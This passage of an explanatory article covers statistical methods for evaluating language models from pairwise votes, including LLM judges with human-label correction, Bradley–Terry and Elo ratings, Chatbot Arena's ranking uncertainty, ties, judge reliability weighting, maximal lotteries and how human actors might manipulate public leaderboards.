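1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many prompts the judge sees. For evenly matched models and a judge that is right with probability a whichever model is better, ρ is 2a − 1.

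| Judge's accuracy | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 65% | 110 labels |
| 70% | 119 labels |
| 80% | 156 labels |
| 85% | 196 labels |
| 90% | 278 labels |

The better-known limit, that a judge can save at most half the labels, applies only if the judge's rate of agreement with people is no higher than the evaluated model's own score. That condition suits tests where both numbers measure ability at the same task, such as answering multiple-choice questions. In a pairwise evaluation, the model's score is its win rate, which is 50% when the models are evenly matched, so any judge that beats guessing fails the condition. The general limit still applies, which is why values in the table can exceed 200. Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench helped less than doubling the labels would have for all six models.

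High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If people prefer B on 90% of prompts and the judge always picks B, they agree 90% of the time, but the judge's verdicts contain no information about which prompts B loses.

The proof covers two-way verdicts, randomly collected labels and corrections that are unbiased without assumptions about the judge. Dorner and colleagues found that letting the judge give probabilities instead of a firm choice increased the savings somewhat. Sampling separately within groups of prompts can also help, but it rarely saved more than half the labels when the evaluated model was as strong as the judge.

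### The company's decision

The company now has people judge a random 100 of its 400 questions. They give B 53%, while the judge gives B 58% on the same questions and 56.7% on the other 300. If the correlation between the human and model verdicts is 0.53, the best λ is 0.48, and the corrected win rate is

53 + 0.48 × (56.7 − 58) = 52.4%

The standard error is 4.4 points and the interval is about 44% to 61%. The judge's verdicts clearly favor B, but the company can't yet say that people prefer it. To detect a true win rate of 55% with 80% power, the company would need about 780 human labels, or about 560 if it also used a very large number of model verdicts. If B is much cheaper and the company only needs to rule out a win rate below 40%, it already has enough evidence to switch.

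## Ranking many models from pairwise votes

Suppose the company now has 500 customer questions and ten candidate models instead of two. It can compare every model with one fixed model, called a common baseline, or compare all the models with one another.

### A common baseline or every pair

If one of the ten models is the baseline, each question needs nine comparisons, or 4,500 for 500 questions. Comparing every pair takes 45 per question, or 22,500 in total. An eleventh model would add 500 comparisons if each model is compared only with the baseline, and 5,000 if every pair is compared.

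For the same number of comparisons, though, comparing every model with a baseline measures most differences less precisely than comparing random pairs. Suppose the company makes 4,500 comparisons between randomly chosen models, about 100 per pair. If the models are about equally strong, the difference between any two scores has a standard error of about 16 points on the 400-point scale. If the company instead compares each model only with a baseline, the standard error is 22 points for two models other than the baseline, although a correlation of 0.5 between their results on the same questions would reduce it to about 16.

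A baseline much weaker or stronger than the candidates requires more comparisons. If every candidate beats it 95% of the time, for example, the company needs about five times as many as with an evenly matched baseline. The choice of baseline can also favour a model whose style happens to contrast well with the baseline's. A reasonable compromise is to use the baseline to identify the two or three leading models, then compare those directly.

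### Fitting the scores

When the verdicts cover many different pairs, the Bradley–Terry model can turn them into one score per language model. The software finds the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. With these scores, each language model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

One score per model also determines the win rate for every pair, because the odds multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time.

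Suppose the company compares each of these pairs 100 times, and A beats C only 60 times. No set of three scores fits all three results. The best fit places A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C, which predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time, and A beats C 63% of the time. A's predicted wins still add up to its actual 120, but each predicted win rate is off by about three percentage points. An evaluator can find such misfits by comparing the observed and predicted win rates for every pair.

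The comparisons also have to link all the models, directly or through other models. If no model in one group is ever compared with a model in another, the data can't show how far apart the groups are. A model that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting score, so the software needs a prior that limits extreme scores.

### Elo updates and Bradley–Terry fits

Chess ratings use a different method. The Elo system changes the two players' ratings after each game:

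new R_A = R_A + K × (y − E)

Here y is 1 if A wins, ½ if A ties and 0 if A loses. E is A's win probability, calculated from the old ratings, and K sets the step size. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, its rating rises to 1516 and then falls to 1498.5, leaving B about three points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes about three points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once and gives the two models equal scores.

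Elo's sequential updates suit players whose strength changes. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that such scores adapt to new conditions but never settle, while a fit to all the data converges on the true scores if they exist. A fixed version of a language model doesn't improve with practice, so the Bradley–Terry fit is usually better. Chatbot Arena switched to it in December 2023, when it had over 130,000 votes, and LMSYS reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that the switch made ratings much more stable. News reports still often call Arena's scores Elo ratings.

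### Choosing which pairs to compare

Arena has to divide its visitors' votes among hundreds of models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's founding paper, describes an algorithm that actively chooses which pairs to show. Under Arena's policy of April 2026, publicly available models usually have an equal chance of selection, but new and leading models can appear more often. At least 20% of comparisons are between two public models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard, and with that many votes its score is still uncertain by about 20 points either way.

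Arena reweights the votes when it fits the Bradley–Terry model, so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores. Real preferences follow Bradley–Terry only roughly, so a language model's score depends partly on which opponents it faces most often. If they followed it exactly, the choice of opponents would affect only the precision of the scores.

A company running its own evaluation can start with random pairs, then add comparisons between models whose order is unclear and matters to the decision. If the company is considering only the top two, it doesn't need to determine whether a model is eighth or ninth.

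### How little a few points mean

The table uses Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, which had 9.2 million votes on 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points. The last column converts each gap in points into Carbon's expected win rate, counting a tie as half a win.

| Opponent | Score | Gap | Carbon's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2nd | 1520 | 7 | 51.0% |
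| Claude Opus 5.5 (High), 5th | 1507 | 20 | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High), 10th | 1501 | 26 | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1458 | 69 | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1436 | 91 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1305 | 222 | 78.2% |

Even the tenth-ranked model should win about 46 of every 100 comparisons with the leader. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena describes as offering solid performance at a hundredth of the price, should win 37.

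Small changes in score can also move a model many places. In early September, IT之家 listed Muse Spark 1.2 in fifth place with 1499 ± 10 points, based on 3,240 votes. By 22 November it had fallen to fifteenth with 1493 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained four points over the same period but fell from eighth to eleventh, because stronger models had joined the leaderboard.

### From intervals to ranks

Arena publishes a rank spread beside each rank to show this uncertainty. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire score interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. In Arena's scores from another day in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th with 1485 ± 10 points. Because eight models had intervals entirely above 1495, its best possible rank was 9; its worst possible rank was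 50.

Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, even when their scores clearly differ. On the same day, the second model had 1522 ± 5 points and the fourth had 1507 ± 6. If the errors are independent, the 95% margin for the difference is √(5² + 6²), or about 8 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. Yet the models' rank spreads were 1–3 and 3–10, which overlap at third place. The interval for the difference between two models' scores is a better basis for comparing them.

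### Ties and what they show

Counting a tie as half a win for each model is only one option. Roger Davidson's model, published in 1970, gives ties a probability of their own:

P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−d/2) / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

Here d is s_A − s_B, ν controls how common ties are, and Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. If ν is 1.125, two equally strong models tie 36% of the time. With the same ν, if A wins 69% of the comparisons that have a winner, it wins 46% of all comparisons, B wins 20%, and 34% are ties.

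Counting those ties as half wins gives A a win rate of 63%, which corresponds to a 90-point lead. Leaving them out gives a 141-point lead. Both leads come from the same votes, so scores calculated under different tie rules aren't comparable. When Arena leaves ties out, the gap between its first and tenth models grows from 29 points to 36, but the order near the top barely changes.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, dispute that a tie is evidence of equal ability. They suggest that a tie usually reflects the prompt, since any model can answer a very easy question. They went through three sets of Arena votes in order, predicting each result from the models' current scores and then updating the scores. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. Skipping the updates after ties raised prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on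 the rating system, even though ties were still among the results to be predicted. Skipping the same number of updates at random had no such benefit.

The team also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The score gap had little effect, as ties were only 4% to 11% less likely among the pairs with the largest gaps.

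That last result is consistent with Davidson's model. With the same ν, increasing the gap from zero to 200 points lowers the probability of a tie only from 36% to 32%, a relative fall of about 10%. The gains in accuracy are also small, and they come from sequential updates, where each tie moves the latest scores. Fitting all the votes at once may not benefit as much.

How often models tie also depends on which models are compared. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that different versions of one model tied in 44% of votes and unrelated models in 35%. At most levels of closeness in score, a difference remained between the two kinds of pairs. An evaluator should therefore keep the ties, report how common they are for each pair, and check whether leaving them out changes the ranking. For a buyer, frequent ties between two models suggest choosing the cheaper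 one.

### Similar models and the limits of one score

Bakshi and colleagues also tested whether one score per model predicts how often related models beat each other. They used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024 and added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (s_A − s_B)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A larger k means one model wins more often than the gap in scores implies. After dropping ties, the team estimated k for three types of related-model pairs.

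| Relationship | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Other models from the same developer | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that had a winner. Their results against the same other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

Economists have expected this pattern since 1960, when Gerard Debreu gave the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. Listeners can easily agree on which recording is better because the recordings differ in only a few details, whereas choosing between different pieces is a matter of taste. Similarly, two versions of a model answer in mostly the same way, so a small improvement can decide many comparisons. Votes from 2025 support this explanation, because the effect was stronger for pairs of models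 with more similar wording. In an earlier set of votes, though, the similarity of the answers didn't fully account for the effect.

The evidence is weaker for newer models. In 135,634 votes from 2025, the multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, but the intervals were wide. Counting ties as half wins, as Arena does, lowers the 2024 multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

Correcting for the effect hardly changes the 2024 leaderboard, moving no model by more than 8 points, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The correction is also small when two versions have similar scores. A 20-point lead implies a 52.9% win rate, and multiplying the lead by 1.37 raises that only to 53.9%.

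To find out whether a new version beats the old one, a developer should still compare them directly. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 direct votes gave a win rate with a typical error of 3 points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many were collected. About 400 direct votes would match that, and more direct votes would reduce the error further.

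### Preferences that run in a circle

A single score per model also can't describe a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can happen even if every judge has consistent preferences. Suppose a third of users rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes, but a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

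The fit can also rank a model below one that it beats. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, B ranks first because it has the highest average win rate, although A beats every opponent. B is the better choice if the alternative might be C, but a company choosing between A and B should look at how they did against each other.

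Cycles seem to matter little in Arena's overall results. Bakshi and colleagues tested a model that allows for them, and it predicted new votes hardly any better than ordinary scores did. But averages over many users and prompts can hide cycles within smaller groups. An evaluator with few models can check for cycles in the direct results between every three models, as long as the win rates are clearly different from 50%.

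### When a few votes decide the order

Some ranks can be insecure even when a leaderboard has many votes. In the November scores with rank spreads, the leader had 4,273 votes and was 4 points ahead of the second model. If its opponents were about as strong as it was, removing roughly 50 of its wins, about 1% of its votes and a tiny fraction of all votes on the leaderboard, would have erased the lead. Removing only the leader's wins is a harsh test, but the result agrees with the intervals, which also showed no clear winner.

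A model's rank can also depend on which other models are included. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, removed one model family at a time from a public Arena dataset with 55 models and over 100,000 votes. This shifted some of the remaining models by one to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of votes at random could explain only part of this movement.

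An evaluator can test a ranking by refitting it several times, leaving out one judge, one group of related prompts or one model at a time. If the winner changes, the report should name the judge, prompts or model responsible.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

The ordinary fit gives every judge's verdicts the same weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, instead estimate a reliability γ for each judge along with the models' scores:

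log-odds that judge k prefers A to B = γ_k × (s_A − s_B)

A judge with a γ near zero chooses almost at random, so its verdicts have little effect on the scores. A judge with a high γ usually prefers the higher-scoring model even when the score gap is small. In one panel of eight judges, γ ranged from 0.05 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 3.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking. With a score gap of 0.3, the DeepSeek judge would prefer the higher-scoring model 50.3% of the time and Kimi 74%.

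In simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The ordinary fit's intervals missed the true scores more often as the data grew, because they narrowed around biased estimates. On real comparisons of 45 models by 18 judges, the new method's intervals were about an eighth narrower.

The test against human votes was less conclusive. With ten model judges on early Chatbot Arena data, the correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.970 to 0.996. Xu and colleagues note that their method ranked GPT-4 first, while the ordinary fit ranked it third. But GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, and both scores had margins of about 0.21, so the data don't show which model was better.

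The main risk is that γ measures how well a judge fits the shared ranking, which may be wrong. If most judges favour long answers, the method can give the most weight to those with the strongest length bias. It also assumes that each judge is equally reliable on every kind of task and that judges make independent errors, but the errors in Kohli's nine-judge panel were not independent. The evaluator still needs human labels to check that the judges with high γ are also accurate.

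### Maximal lotteries for divided populations

When groups of users want different things, a company may be able to replace the ranking with a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s that gives each model a probability of selection. A model drawn with these probabilities will, on average, win at least half of its comparisons with any opponent. A model that beats every other gets a probability of 100%. If three models beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, each gets a third. Adding an identical copy of a model splits that model's probability between the copies without affecting the other models. The company can offer the models with a probability above zero as a shortlist or divide its traffic among them.

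The lottery can change abruptly after a small shift in the mix of users. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two language groups. English speakers prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, each with 80% of the votes. Spanish speakers agree on A over B and B over C, but 80% of them prefer C to A. If English speakers make up 51% of users, A narrowly beats C and gets all the probability. If they make up 49%, C narrowly beats A, and the lottery gives A and C about half each.

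This change gains very little. With 49% English speakers, choosing A outright would win 80% of comparisons with B and 49.4% with C. The lottery wins 50% against each, which is 30 percentage points worse against B and only 0.6 points better against C.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery that maximizes the lowest win rate in any group. They tested it on Arena votes grouped by prompt language and on HUMAINE votes grouped by ethnicity, setting aside a fifth of the votes to check the results. On Arena, the ordinary lottery put most of its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery also gave some probability to models such as o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones.

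Both lotteries need direct results for many pairs of models, and the robust version needs them for every group. Small groups may have few or no votes on some pairs, and the method treats a pair without votes as an even match. If the company knows each user's language, choosing the best model for each language is simpler than drawing one at random.

### Manipulated leaderboards

A high rank brings publicity and customers, so some people have a reason to manipulate the rankings. Using the same 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues simulated three kinds of manipulation: dishonest votes, prompts that favour one model, and extra models that weaken its rivals.

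| Manipulation | Largest gain | Limit in the test | Access needed | Proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 20 places | Votes equal to 10% of the dataset | Many votes and a way to recognise the models | Bot detection, verified accounts, checks for one-sided voting |
| Prompts | 15 places | Votes equal to 10% of the dataset | Many prompts on subjects or in languages where the model does well | Weighting groups of prompts evenly |
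| Extra models | 15 places | Ten copies of one model | Permission to enter models | Limits on similar entries, a different weighting of wins |

Most models gained less than these maximums. Extra models typically raised the target by one to seven places, while dishonest votes moved 42% of the models by more than ten places. Smaller gains took fewer votes, and a rise of two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. Combining extra models with selected prompts moved one model up 45 places, but only nine models gained more than ten places.

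The results for prompts and extra models probably overstate the risk, because the researchers simulated new votes by copying existing ones, including votes in languages with as few as 20 comparisons. If a model had won some of those comparisons by luck, copying them added more lucky wins, whereas new votes would have shown its true strength. The main results for dishonest votes also assume that the attacker knows which models wrote the answers. In a separate test, the researchers identified open-weight models with over 80% precision but were less successful with models available only through a paid service.

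The team didn't attempt any manipulation on a live leaderboard. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset's size, so 2% of the votes on Arena's main text leaderboard would now be about 185,000. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for a single task, are easier targets.

The defences also have drawbacks. Requiring verified accounts discourages casual visitors as well as attackers. Giving every language equal weight limits the effect of a flood of prompts in one language, but the result then no longer reflects how often people use each one. Giving more weight to wins by models with strong records, as proposed, cut the largest gain produced by extra models from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.7 places to 2.8.

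A company running its own evaluation controls who votes and which models take part, so it can prevent most of this. It should fix the list of models and the mix of prompts before collecting verdicts. If one team enters five versions of its model and another enters one, the company should also refit the ranking with only one version from each team.
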